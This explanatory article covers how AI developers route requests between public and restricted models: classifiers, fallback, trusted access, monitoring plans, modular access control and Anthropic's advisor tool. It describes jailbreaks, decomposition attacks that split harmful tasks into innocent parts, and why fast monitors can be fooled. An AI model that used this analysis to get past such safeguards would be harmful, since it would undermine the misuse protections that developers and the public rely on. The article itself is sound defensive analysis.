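# Routing requests from a public AI model to a restricted stronger model through a gatekeeper

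## What a gatekeeper between two AI models does

Some AI developers offer a public model that anyone may use and a restricted model that is more capable or has fewer filters. The restricted model answers only certain requests or certain users. A gatekeeper between the two models consists of the filters, identity checks and rules that determine whether a request reaches the restricted model and whether its answer goes back to the user. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that sort requests and answers into allowed and blocked, do much of the automated work.

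The public and restricted models can share one underlying model, as Anthropic's current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Suppose a programmer maintains a small clinic's booking website and asks a public model to update its old code. Most of the work is routine, such as replacing outdated libraries, writing tests and tidying the database. But the programmer also suspects a flaw in the login page and wants to know, before taking the site offline for a week, whether an outsider could get in through it. Finding out requires an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, and an AI developer may allow only its restricted model to write exploits.

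The same exploit would help a burglar just as much. Such abilities are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic's example is scanning a codebase for weaknesses, which it wants defenders to do with its models but which can also be the first step of an attack. Whether an ability is worth withholding depends on its uplift, which is how much the model adds to a user's power to do harm beyond the tools already available. If a freely available model would write the same exploit, blocking the request makes the clinic's work harder without hindering the burglar.

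### Escalation, fallback and separate access

Under escalation, the public model manages the job and sends only the login subtask to the gatekeeper for examination. If the subtask passes, the restricted model answers it, and the public model uses the result to continue the job. The restricted model does not work on the libraries or the database.

Fallback works in the opposite direction. The stronger model takes every request by default, and when a classifier flags one, a weaker model answers it instead of the system refusing. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with this setup in June 2026. The stronger model would do nearly all of the programmer's job, and any answer about the login would come from the weaker one.

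With separate access, the developer makes the main decision before the conversation starts. The programmer applies, the developer checks who is applying and why, and the programmer, if approved, then works directly with the less restricted model. Developers call this trusted access. It combines easily with the other arrangements, and Anthropic runs it alongside fallback, offering Fable with its classifiers to the public and Mythos to vetted organisations.

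### When the checker is unsure

A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. The clinic's subtask will probably get a middling score, because it clearly concerns breaking into a website and nothing in the code proves that the person asking is allowed to try.

In an escalation system, borderline requests can stay with the public model, because the gatekeeper sends a request to the stronger model only if it finds a reason to. If the gatekeeper fails, or receives a kind of request it wasn't trained on, the programmer doesn't get an answer. In a fallback system, the same failure sends the request to the stronger model, because requests go there by default. A fallback system also exposes the stronger model to all of the traffic, while an escalation system exposes it only to the subtasks that the public model sends up.

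Developers who choose fallback can compensate by moving the threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. If the margin is wide enough, fallback handles borderline requests much as escalation does, by sending them to the weaker model. The margin helps less with a harmful request that looks entirely ordinary, because its score falls well outside the margin.

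With separate access, the applicant has the burden of proof. A reviewer who cannot tell whether the programmer works for the clinic can ask for evidence or decline, and the clinic waits in the meantime. After approval, the user gets the benefit of the doubt. This is the purpose of the arrangement, but it would also make an approved account worth stealing.

### Five things to check

A gatekeeper can check who is asking, what they are asking for, the surrounding context, the stronger model's response, and what the requests add up to over time. Few systems need all five checks for every request, but each covers something the others miss.

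Who is asking matters most when legitimate and malicious work look the same. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, do the same things as criminal hackers. Anthropic says the difference in such work lies in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A gatekeeper cannot settle that from the wording of the clinic's request. For its cyber access programme Daybreak, OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely, and it does not approve applicants automatically. Even when a gatekeeper has verified someone's identity, that is weak evidence of what the person will do next.

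Classifiers are well suited to checking what the user asks for, but the developer has to decide which requests within a subject to restrict. Anthropic's cyber classifiers work with four categories that range from prohibited uses, such as ransomware, to benign ones, such as debugging. The restrictions can change over time. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, with the September 2026 version, the company began to let its public model find software flaws but kept sending exploit-writing requests to weaker models. The programmer could therefore learn from the public model that the login page has a flaw, but would have to look elsewhere for proof that someone could exploit it.

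Context includes material the user never typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. An old server log full of someone else's break-in attempts might be enough to block the clinic's routine request. Context can also rightly count against a user, for instance if the files show that the login page belongs to a different company. Escalation makes context harder to check, because if the public model passes up only a technical question about one function, the gatekeeper doesn't see the clinic, the job or the conversation.

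The fourth check examines the answer, because jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) can defeat the earlier checks. Some jailbreaks make the answer look harmless to anyone who has not read the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces separate classifiers for questions and answers with one that judges the answer as the model writes it, taking into account the conversation that led to it.

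They then had people try to get past both designs to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older design yielded 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries. The newer one yielded 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate, but used about 50% more compute. Both counts are small and the designs were guarding different Claude models, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The direction seems plausible, because a classifier that sees the question has more information to judge from.

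All four of these checks can pass a request that is harmful only in combination with others. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and combines the answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines the attack as a harmful intent and a sequence of requests that together accomplish it, though no single request does. The harmful tasks in the paper take three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. A stateless monitor, which judges each request or conversation alone, can't detect the attack if the parts arrive separately. A stateful monitor also uses earlier requests, so someone has to store them. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 partly to catch attacks that stretch over many requests. OpenAI may temporarily limit access once an account's activity passes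 certain thresholds.

This fifth check is hard to apply to escalated requests. Even in legitimate use, the public model splits a job and sends up one piece, so a gatekeeper that receives only pieces cannot treat a single piece without context as a warning sign.

### Routing by cost

Most systems that pass requests between a small model and a large one are designed to save money, not to improve safety. Large models are expensive to run and many requests are easy, so a model cascade lets the small model answer what it can. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the small model to be confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong, using a training objective confusingly named "Gatekeeper". Requests for which the small model's confidence falls below a threshold then go to the large model.

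The savings depend on passing on the right requests. If the small model costs a fifth as much to run as the large one, passing on every request costs 1.2 times as much as using the large model alone, because each request runs on both. Passing on nothing reduces the cost to 0.2 times, but users get the small model's mistakes. The ideal small model passes on exactly the requests it would get wrong. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) has a similar economic aim, with a cheaper model that consults a stronger one on decisions it cannot solve.

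A question's difficulty is a poor guide to its danger. A cost cascade should send a hard question about tax law to the stronger model, and the question does not need to be blocked for safety. But a cascade designed only for cost and accuracy should also send up a hard question about a weapon, and the harder the question, the more reliably a well-tuned cascade will send it to the model best able to answer. A developer who wants both savings and safety needs two separate decisions, even if one piece of software makes them.

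Cascades do have a use inside the gatekeeper. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier screens every exchange and sends about a tenth of them to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute, which decides whether to block. The first classifier can err towards flagging harmless exchanges, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this design reduced the compute needed for checking by a factor of 5.4.

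### A good classifier and a rare harm

A false positive is a harmless request that the gatekeeper blocks. Even an accurate classifier produces many false positives when harmful requests are rare. For example, if ten out of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones would block about ten harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

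| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

The gatekeeper blocks about 10,000 harmless requests to stop about ten harmful ones, so only about one in a thousand blocked requests is harmful. Raising the catch rate to 99.9% would barely change the figures in the table, but halving the false-positive rate would prevent about 5,000 mistaken blocks.

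Real systems can do far better than the hypothetical 1%. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At that rate, it would flag 500 out of a million requests. If ten of those were harmful, there would still be about fifty harmless requests for each harmful one. The 0.05% figure is also for a narrow subject, weapons of mass destruction. Cybersecurity is harder to separate out because so much ordinary programming is closely related to it.

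Research benchmarks can hide the problem because, as Pramod and colleagues point out, misuse is common in a benchmark built to study it but rare in the world. They therefore report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless cases. That is a sensible way to compare monitors, but a 10% false alarm rate would be far too high for a product, because the hypothetical million requests would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

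An average false-positive rate can also hide much higher rates for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper by Sharma and colleagues that introduced the predecessor system, reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% on a standard set of chemistry questions and 26% on a set of much harder ones. The classifier would therefore block expert chemists most often, although they have the most use for a strong model. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough at chemistry to distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones.

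The arrangement determines how serious each of those errors is. Under fallback, a blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model, which may be adequate, so a developer can tolerate more false positives than it could with outright refusals. The weaker model might be good enough for the clinic's login page but not for a chemist working at the forefront of the field, who therefore has a reason to apply for trusted access.

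The 99% is the least reliable number in the example because it assumes a fixed set of ten harmful requests. A person whose request fails can reword it and try again, and a jailbreak that works once may work for others. The calculation also doesn't account for decomposition attacks, because each part of such an attack, taken individually, belongs in the table's bottom row with the clinic's requests.

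## Proposals to tie dangerous knowledge to verified users

A gatekeeper that has to stop every harmful request must be close to perfect, but one that only has to catch a harmful user at some point over hundreds of requests can miss most of them. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published in January 2024 by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, bases a plan on this difference. It predates Anthropic's and OpenAI's current programmes for vetted users. People could jailbreak the leading models of the time, and ten years of research on the problem had brought only slow progress. Greenblatt wanted a plan that would work even if models stayed as easy to fool as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

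The attacker he had in mind was a small group without top experts that wants to build a biological weapon and would get stuck without help. He assumed such a group would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, so it would have to ask at least hundreds of questions. He said he was not a biosecurity expert and could be wrong about this.

Under the plan, the developer removes sensitive biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the training data of its general model, then checks that the model is weak at the subject. Anyone may use this model. For people who need biology, the developer trains a copy further on the removed material and offers it through a separate interface with its own conditions of access.

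The general model is the only layer that doesn't depend on spotting bad intentions, since a jailbreak can't extract what the model never learned. The other layers protect the biology endpoint. Checking users' identities, for instance by passport, makes it hard for banned users to open a second account and makes prosecution possible. A higher price, perhaps five times the normal one, encourages users to take their other work elsewhere and pays for the monitoring. Greenblatt would also train the biology model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but he didn't consider this layer essential.

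The system relies mainly on the monitors, a group of AI models that look for signs of bioterrorism or jailbreaking. One might see only the question, another only the answer, and another a paraphrase. An attacker then has to fool all of them without seeing how any of them reacts. Hiding text from a monitor also makes it harder for the monitor to spot misuse, so the developer has to balance how much each one sees. Human experts read the exchanges that the monitors rate most suspicious, plus some random ones. If they find evidence of an attack, the developer bans the user permanently and refers the case to the FBI.

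Greenblatt also suggested sending moderately suspicious questions to a weaker model, an early version of fallback. The developer could do this far more often than human review, perhaps for 2% of questions when humans can read only 0.2%. However, a user may notice the weaker answer and try again with different wording.

### Why he thought imperfect monitors could be enough

Suppose humans can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of questions, an attacker needs 100 answers, and each harmful question has a 5% chance of being in that 0.1%. The chance that all 100 questions escape review is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The developer therefore catches the attacker 99.4% of the time, even though the monitor misses 19 out of 20 harmful questions.

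The chance of catching an attacker depends on how many answers they need. It is 79% for 30 answers and 40% for ten. Greenblatt acknowledged that a model might help a great deal by giving just one to 30 really good answers. He thought this unlikely, but said it might be a crux.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of being caught is independent for each question. Someone who finds a technique that reliably fools the monitors is much more likely to succeed, and Greenblatt named this as the way his plan would fail. He hoped that few people could develop such a technique when each failed attempt might end in a ban. Even if each attacker has a 99.4% chance of being stopped, there is roughly a 70% chance that at least one out of 200 gets through. To limit this risk, Greenblatt proposed that the developer be required to close the endpoint or pay for much better monitoring if more than three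 FBI investigations were open at once.

Aidan O'Gara, whose essay on making models harder to fool had prompted the proposal, objected that the plan still depends on automated monitors, which attackers can also fool. Having humans read everything would avoid the problem but cost too much. O'Gara considered a user who pays $20 a month and asks ten questions a day. If a reviewer needs 15 seconds per question, review would cost $6.25 a month at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15. Automated monitors would therefore have to screen out most of the traffic before human review, but published attacks often beat such detectors at least half the time.

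Greenblatt replied that his monitors could fail far more often than that, because a 5% catch rate was enough, and that the attackers in those studies could probably keep trying until something worked. O'Gara agreed that existing models could probably reach the required level, but pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested the whole arrangement. Greenblatt's reply seems right, but the monitors would still have to meet this lower standard against people who are trying to fool them. Greenblatt proposed testing this with a red team of biology and AI experts who know the outline of the defences. The plan would pass if asking about 50 varied questions would very probably get them caught.

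He didn't think the same design would work for cybersecurity. A good general model would probably be able to help with hacking whatever the developer did, so there would be no harmless version to offer the public. But he thought AI would mainly make hacking cheaper, and that a developer might keep the damage below $100 million even if it let through tens of thousands of harmful questions. He therefore kept the monitors, human review and bans, but applied them to the main product, where identity checks might not be practical.

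### Matching categories of knowledge to credentials

Greenblatt put a single boundary around biology, whereas Evžen Wybitul, then at ETH Zurich, proposed many smaller ones in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). The paper starts from questions whose danger depends almost entirely on who is asking. For example, a vaccine researcher and an attacker might both want to know which features of a virus human antibodies recognise. A safety system can look for clues in the conversation, but the user can lie there, and an identity document or professional certificate is harder to fake.

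The developer and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and decide what proof a user must give for each. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. As the model produces an answer, the system classifies it and checks whether the user has permission for that category. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and name the verification needed. If the classification is uncertain, the system can let the model finish but keep fuller records and review the answer before releasing it.

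Restricting dangerous knowledge to verified users looks like a clear improvement for questions that a developer already refuses, provided that the verification is strict enough, because a legitimate user can choose to get verified instead of accepting the refusal.

The harder case is decomposition attacks, which rely on questions that models answer today. Wybitul proposes that models refuse such questions by default in the restricted categories, so that an attacker needs real credentials and not just clever wording. This helps only if at least one necessary part of the harmful project falls into a restricted category. He concedes that some harmful projects may break down entirely into knowledge that harmless work also needs, which would force the developer to either burden everyone or leave the attack possible.

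To estimate the burden on users, Wybitul considered a crude system that requires verification for everything related to pathogens. He searched the topic labels of a million anonymised Claude conversations for biological keywords and estimated that 0.85% of requests would require verification. He considered this acceptable, since classifiers at the time wrongly refused around 0.5%. His estimate could be too high because keywords such as "neuro" and "cell" cover plenty of biology unrelated to pathogens. It could also be too low because the conversations came from Claude's consumer plans, and professional biologists may well work elsewhere. As with the chemistry questions, specialists would bear most of the burden, and a microbiologist in a country without a recognised certificate might remain unable to get access. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such people. He also warns that linking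 real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

### Making the knowledge itself trigger the check

This scheme depends on recognising the category of an answer. Wybitul describes three ways to do this and says that nobody had validated any of them for this purpose. A developer could train a separate model for each set of permissions, which would be very secure but far too expensive. The developer could instead use external classifiers, which already exist, or keep each kind of restricted knowledge in its own part of one model and monitor whether that part activates.

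This third option relies on gradient routing, a way to control which of a language model's parameters each piece of training data can adjust. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Parameters are the numbers that determine a model's output. The model learns by adjusting them repeatedly, and the gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment. The developer labels the training data and gives each label a mask, usually made of ones that let adjustments through and zeros that block them. If texts about virology can adjust only one small group of parameters, what the model learns from them has to be stored in that group.

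Wybitul proposes removing the restricted knowledge from a model, then training a new model to imitate the cleaned one. The new model would have a small added module for each category of restricted knowledge, and would be trained to use a module only when the answer needs it. If someone asked about viruses, the virology module would switch on as the model began to answer. A program outside the model would detect this, check the user's permissions and either stop the answer or let it continue. A jailbreak that kept the module off would also keep the model from using the restricted knowledge. Wybitul calls this method "entirely theoretical".

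Later experiments tested the idea of confining knowledge to one part of a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, directed biology articles to a dedicated part of it, and then deleted that part. The remaining model had less biology knowledge than models of the same general ability trained on filtered data, but needed about 6% more computing to reach that ability. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens (short pieces of text), about as many as for a strictly filtered model, compared with 13 million for a model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training.

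The method also tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. This matters because accurate labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. With gradient routing, once part of the model has specialised in a subject, it also tends to absorb what the model learns from unlabelled texts on that subject.

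Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, went further with a method called GRAM, which confined several subjects at once, each to its own removable module. They trained models of 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run yields 16 versions of the model, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out.

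The researchers measured the effect of removal by comparing each version with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means the two predict text on a subject equally well, and a score of 0.6 means the version does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. With full labels, removing a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. When the researchers hid half the labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. General skill with language also helps a model predict a text on virology, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the dangerous knowledge is left.

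The same experiments tested the training recipe in Greenblatt's plan. The researchers trained a general model without the four subjects, then trained a separate copy further on each subject. The copies did about as well as GRAM, but a developer would have to run several full models, which is wasteful if few people use some of them. Small add-on modules trained afterward didn't require several full models and also matched GRAM in the main test. GRAM did better when several modules were on together or when labels were missing.

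None of this tests Wybitul's automatic check, because in GRAM the operator chooses the modules before the model reads the question, and the model does not switch them on according to the subject. A developer could use GRAM to give a vetted virology laboratory a different version of the model from everyone else's, but would still have to decide in advance who gets which version.

The researchers measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help someone with a real task, and didn't train the models to follow instructions, as commercial chatbots are trained to do. They tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that removal was more effective in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Some dangerous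 knowledge may be too closely tied to useful knowledge for any method to separate. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from documents a user provides. One reply in the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work was that the developer could monitor uploads, and that supplying a whole field of knowledge this way would take a lot of computing. That may be true, but the developer would again be relying on a monitor.

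### When the checker understands less than the model

A monitor that examines every exchange has to be fast and cheap to run, so developers often make it weaker than the model it guards. The model may then understand a request or produce an answer that the monitor can't interpret. Wybitul calls this a capability gap and gives it as a reason to put the check inside the model. Greenblatt addressed it by including at least one monitor as capable as the model, and suggested running only some of the monitors on each question to save money.

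Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that in some cases the gap is impossible to close from outside. Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make it produce harmful answers. The adversarial prompts take about as long to generate as the innocent ones, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish the two.

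The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several since 1996. Their security, like that of most cryptography, rests on assumptions about which calculations are hard. The proof needs time-lock puzzles because they guarantee that a slow, powerful model can work out some things that a fast filter cannot.

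Greenblatt's calculation would not hold for such a model. If fast monitors can't tell harmful questions from innocent ones, they will flag both equally often, so a harmful question has a 0.1% chance of human review instead of 5%. The chance of catching someone within 100 questions then drops from 99.4% to about 10%.

But the theorem shows only that such a model can exist. Ball and colleagues constructed one for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but they point out that cryptographic flaws that once looked artificial have later caused real losses, including the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a system built on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but developers can't learn from it whether their own models have the flaw, how often real classifiers fail, or how many attackers those classifiers deter.

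The result also depends on the filter's speed. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) state that filtering prompts alone can't work "provided the filter is substantially cheaper than the model it guards". The main theorem therefore doesn't cover a checker as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to make the checker itself safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. That objection is weaker if the developer runs such a checker on only a small share of requests. The theorem also assumes that the filter can't see the model's internal workings, so it doesn't rule out Wybitul's design, though it doesn't show that the design would work either.

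They prove a separate result about filters that read answers, which holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to judge from the answer itself, as with a complicated business plan whose bad effects don't appear until later.

The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) left out all these conditions. The group published the work at a conference under a more modest title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

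### Who would decide on access

Greenblatt and Wybitul both leave the developer in charge of verification. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would give that role to regulators, such as national AI safety institutes working to common international standards. It divides AI systems into three tiers by purpose. Systems for learning are deliberately limited and open to everyone, including anonymous users. Systems for research and development require more identification and record-keeping as they become more capable. The most powerful systems are available only to vetted organisations, and their developers are not allowed to publish the weights (the files that would let anyone run and modify a copy).

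Four factors determine a system's tier: its capability, how independently it acts, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use together with its safety record. Each factor indicates a tier, and the highest one applies, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational.

MAIAM classifies whole systems, so it is much coarser than Wybitul's categories, and it offers no new way to detect a dangerous request. Toh and Jain accept that restricting the best models concentrates power. They also expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish theirs regardless, and no identity check applies to a model someone has already downloaded.

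## How Anthropic's advisor tool lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one

Anthropic's advisor tool, launched on 9 April 2026, is the closest public example of a model that escalates in the middle of a task. It lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one while it works. Anthropic promised customers close to the intelligence of its large Opus model at close to the cost of the smaller Sonnet, and did not present the tool as a safeguard against misuse. The tool is still a useful example because a gatekeeper for escalated requests would have to work inside the same kind of exchange.

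Anthropic's models come in four classes. From cheapest to most capable, they are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and the class that contains Fable and Mythos.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the clinic's programmer gives the website job to Sonnet and chooses Opus as the advisor. Sonnet is the executor and does the whole job, including reading the files, running the tests and writing the final code. When it faces a decision that looks hard, such as how to rebuild the login, it can call Opus for advice.

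The executor chooses when to call the advisor, but it can't use the call to ask a specific question. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the executor sends an empty input, and anything it wrote there would not reach the advisor.

Anthropic's server then runs the advisor under instructions that Anthropic wrote, and gives it the executor's full transcript as quoted text. The transcript contains the customer's standing instructions, the list of tools, the earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in its current turn. The advisor has no tools, so it can't open another file or run a test. It reasons about the transcript and writes its advice. The server drops the reasoning and passes the advice to the executor, which continues the job. This normally happens within one request from the customer's program, and the output pauses while the advisor runs.

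The advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens long and can be a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, but the executor does not have to follow it. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, a guide for users of the programming agent Claude Code, explains that Claude generally follows the advice but points out the conflict if its own evidence contradicts a specific claim. Unlike the advisor's signal to stop, a gatekeeper's block would have to hold whether or not the executor agreed with it.

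With the advisor tool, the stronger model only gives guidance and the weaker one does the work, unlike the kind of escalation in which the restricted model answers the login subtask itself. Anthropic says the smaller model "escalates without decomposition", in contrast to the common arrangement in which a large model splits up a job and gives the pieces to smaller ones. A gatekeeper would have no separate subtask to examine, so it would have to judge the whole conversation.

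### What the advisor can see

The server gives the advisor the whole conversation, so it can judge each technical question in context. In the clinic's case, it would see the routine work, the programmer's worry about the login page and any sign in the files that the page belonged to someone else. An executor that had misunderstood the situation, or believed a user's false story, couldn't leave out evidence that it was wrong.

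However, the advisor sees the conversation as the customer's program presents it. The program resends the earlier messages with each new request and may have edited them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes limits on such edits in conversations that contain a newer model's reasoning. Anthropic introduced these limits to make its models harder to copy. The customer or user can also influence the advisor through the transcript, so the advisor isn't an independent reader. When Anthropic looked for ways to shorten the advice, which helps control costs, the most effective was a line in the user's message that addressed the advisor directly.

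The transcript doesn't include the customer's other conversations, or anyone else's, so the advisor doesn't help against a decomposition attack spread over several conversations or accounts.

Even within one job, the advisor may not see all the work. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on longer tasks, the main agent can delegate work to subagents that keep their own conversation histories. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* specifies that only the main agent can consult the advisor, which receives the main agent's conversation. The advisor can therefore read the subagents' reports, but not the work that led to them.

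The advisor sees the whole conversation, but this helps it spot misuse only if it checks for misuse. Anthropic doesn't say whether the advisor's instructions include such a check.

### Advice the customer cannot read

The executor always reads the advice in full, but the customer can read it only with some advisor models. Opus 4.8 returns it as plain text, while the newer Opus 5.5 returns an encrypted block that the customer's program has to send back with its next request so that the server can decrypt it for the executor.

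Anthropic decides for each advisor model whether customers may read its advice, and can change that policy without changing the interface. It says it encrypts a model's reasoning to prevent distillation, the use of one model's output to train another without permission, but it gives no reason for encrypting advice.

The encryption hides the advisor's words but not their effect on the work. In an example from *Advisor*, Avilla (2026) asked Sonnet 5 to design the refund part of a payment system, with Opus 5 as the advisor. Avilla told Sonnet to consult Opus before making decisions that would be hard to reverse, and to report what it changed as a result. Sonnet consulted Opus once, and Avilla's program displayed only a notice that the advice was withheld.

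Sonnet then listed seven changes it had made in response, including a second safeguard against refunding more than the original payment and a way for a phone to look up a refund after losing the confirmation. The customer never saw the advice but learned much of its content from this list. The whole session cost 21 cents, including 7 cents for the consultation.

The advice is useful only if it affects what the executor produces, so encryption does little to stop misuse. If the advice contained something dangerous, the executor could repeat it in its own words or build it into the code. A gatekeeper would have to check the advice before the executor received it, or check everything the executor wrote afterwards.

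Anthropic is more cautious about moving reasoning between models. Its measures against distillation include limits on moving sessions or reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. The advisor tool discards the stronger model's reasoning but, by design, passes its conclusions to a model that is often weaker.

### Which models may advise

The advisor must be at least as capable as the executor. Two equally capable models, such as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, can advise each other. In Claude Code, a Fable model can only have another Fable model as its advisor, and Haiku 4.5 can use an advisor but can't be one. If a customer's program names an invalid pair, Anthropic's server rejects the request. Managed Agents checks the pair when the customer saves the agent, when a session begins, and at each consultation.

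These checks compare the two models without regard to who is asking or what the subject is. They make it likely that the advice is worth paying for, but they don't determine whether a particular customer should receive it.

That gap matters more now that Anthropic lists a restricted model, Mythos, as an advisor. In early June 2026, Anthropic's *Advisor tool* listed only Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The current lists also include Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but Anthropic doesn't say there who may name a Mythos advisor.

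According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, Mythos is limited to organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's access programme for the model. Presumably, only those organisations can use Mythos as an advisor, but Anthropic doesn't state this rule in its guides to the tool. The tool's behaviour is consistent with this, since advisor calls count towards the same rate limits as direct calls to the advisor model and fail if that model isn't available. Claude Code's table of permitted pairs doesn't include Mythos.

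If an approved organisation paired Sonnet with a Mythos advisor, a public model would be consulting a restricted one. The main check would be Anthropic's approval of the organisation, as with other trusted access. Anthropic doesn't say whether the organisation could offer that pairing to its own customers, whom Anthropic has not vetted.

### When the advisor declines

After each call, Claude Code shows the user whether the advisor reviewed the conversation, was unavailable or declined. If it declined, the message reads "Advisor declined to advise on this request", and the user can read any reason the advisor gave. Anthropic doesn't explain what causes a decline. The advisor model itself might refuse, or a classifier might stop it.

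Customers who build their own programs get less information. The error codes for a failed consultation cover problems such as overload, a time-out or a transcript that is too long, but none is specific to a decline. A general code covers any other failure, which may include declines.

When a consultation fails, the executor receives an error and continues without the advice. If a decline works the same way, the clinic's programmer still gets whatever help Sonnet can give alone, just as users do when an escalation system leaves their request with the public model.

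A separate Anthropic guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists the models whose safety classifiers can decline a request, including Fable 5, and explains how customers can send declined requests to another model. It doesn't mention advisor calls. Anthropic does warn there that the customer's fallback setting "does not carry over to model calls made from inside tool execution", but the warning concerns subagents, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it also applies to the advisor.

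It is therefore unclear whether the advisor model's classifiers examine the quoted transcript, or whether they check the advice before the executor receives it. Anthropic also doesn't say whether a weaker advisor takes over after a decline. The check on the advice matters most, because some models that can act as executors aren't on the list of models with classifiers. The "declined" outcome suggests that advisor calls get some checking, but it is weak evidence about how the checks work.

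### Who decides when to ask

The executor normally decides when to consult the advisor, but Anthropic's tests suggest that it tends to do so too rarely on programming tasks without extra instructions. Adding a reminder when Haiku 4.5 had not consulted the advisor in its first turn raised the share of tasks it passed by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's results.

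Consulting too early can also do harm. On tasks where the executor would normally have waited until at least the seventh turn, a reminder to consult the advisor before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. According to Anthropic, an early call gives the advisor little to read and can displace a better-timed one. In another test, Anthropic gave Haiku a much stricter instruction to consult before acting. Its pass rate rose by about 7.5 points on a programming benchmark, but its accuracy fell by about 4 points on a web research test.

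All of these results concern how difficult requests are, rather than how dangerous. For safety, an unnecessary consultation is more worrying than a missed one, because it gives the user access to the stronger model's abilities, while a missed one leaves the request with the weaker model. Users can also prompt a consultation themselves, and Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they can write "consult the advisor before you continue". A gatekeeper therefore couldn't treat the executor's decision to call the advisor as evidence that the task needs the stronger model.

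The caps on calls to the advisor don't solve this problem, because customers set them. A customer's program can cap the number of calls in a turn, which is all the work the executor does before it returns to the user. There is no cap by default. In June, the cap applied to each request separately, but it now covers all the requests in a turn. When the executor reaches the cap, it continues without more advice.

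The advisor tool has no cap on calls across a whole conversation, so a customer who wants one has to count the calls and remove the tool once they reach their limit. Claude Code and Managed Agents don't offer a cap either, although customers can set a session budget in Managed Agents. These controls protect customers from unexpectedly large bills. To limit misuse, Anthropic would have to set a cap that customers couldn't raise.

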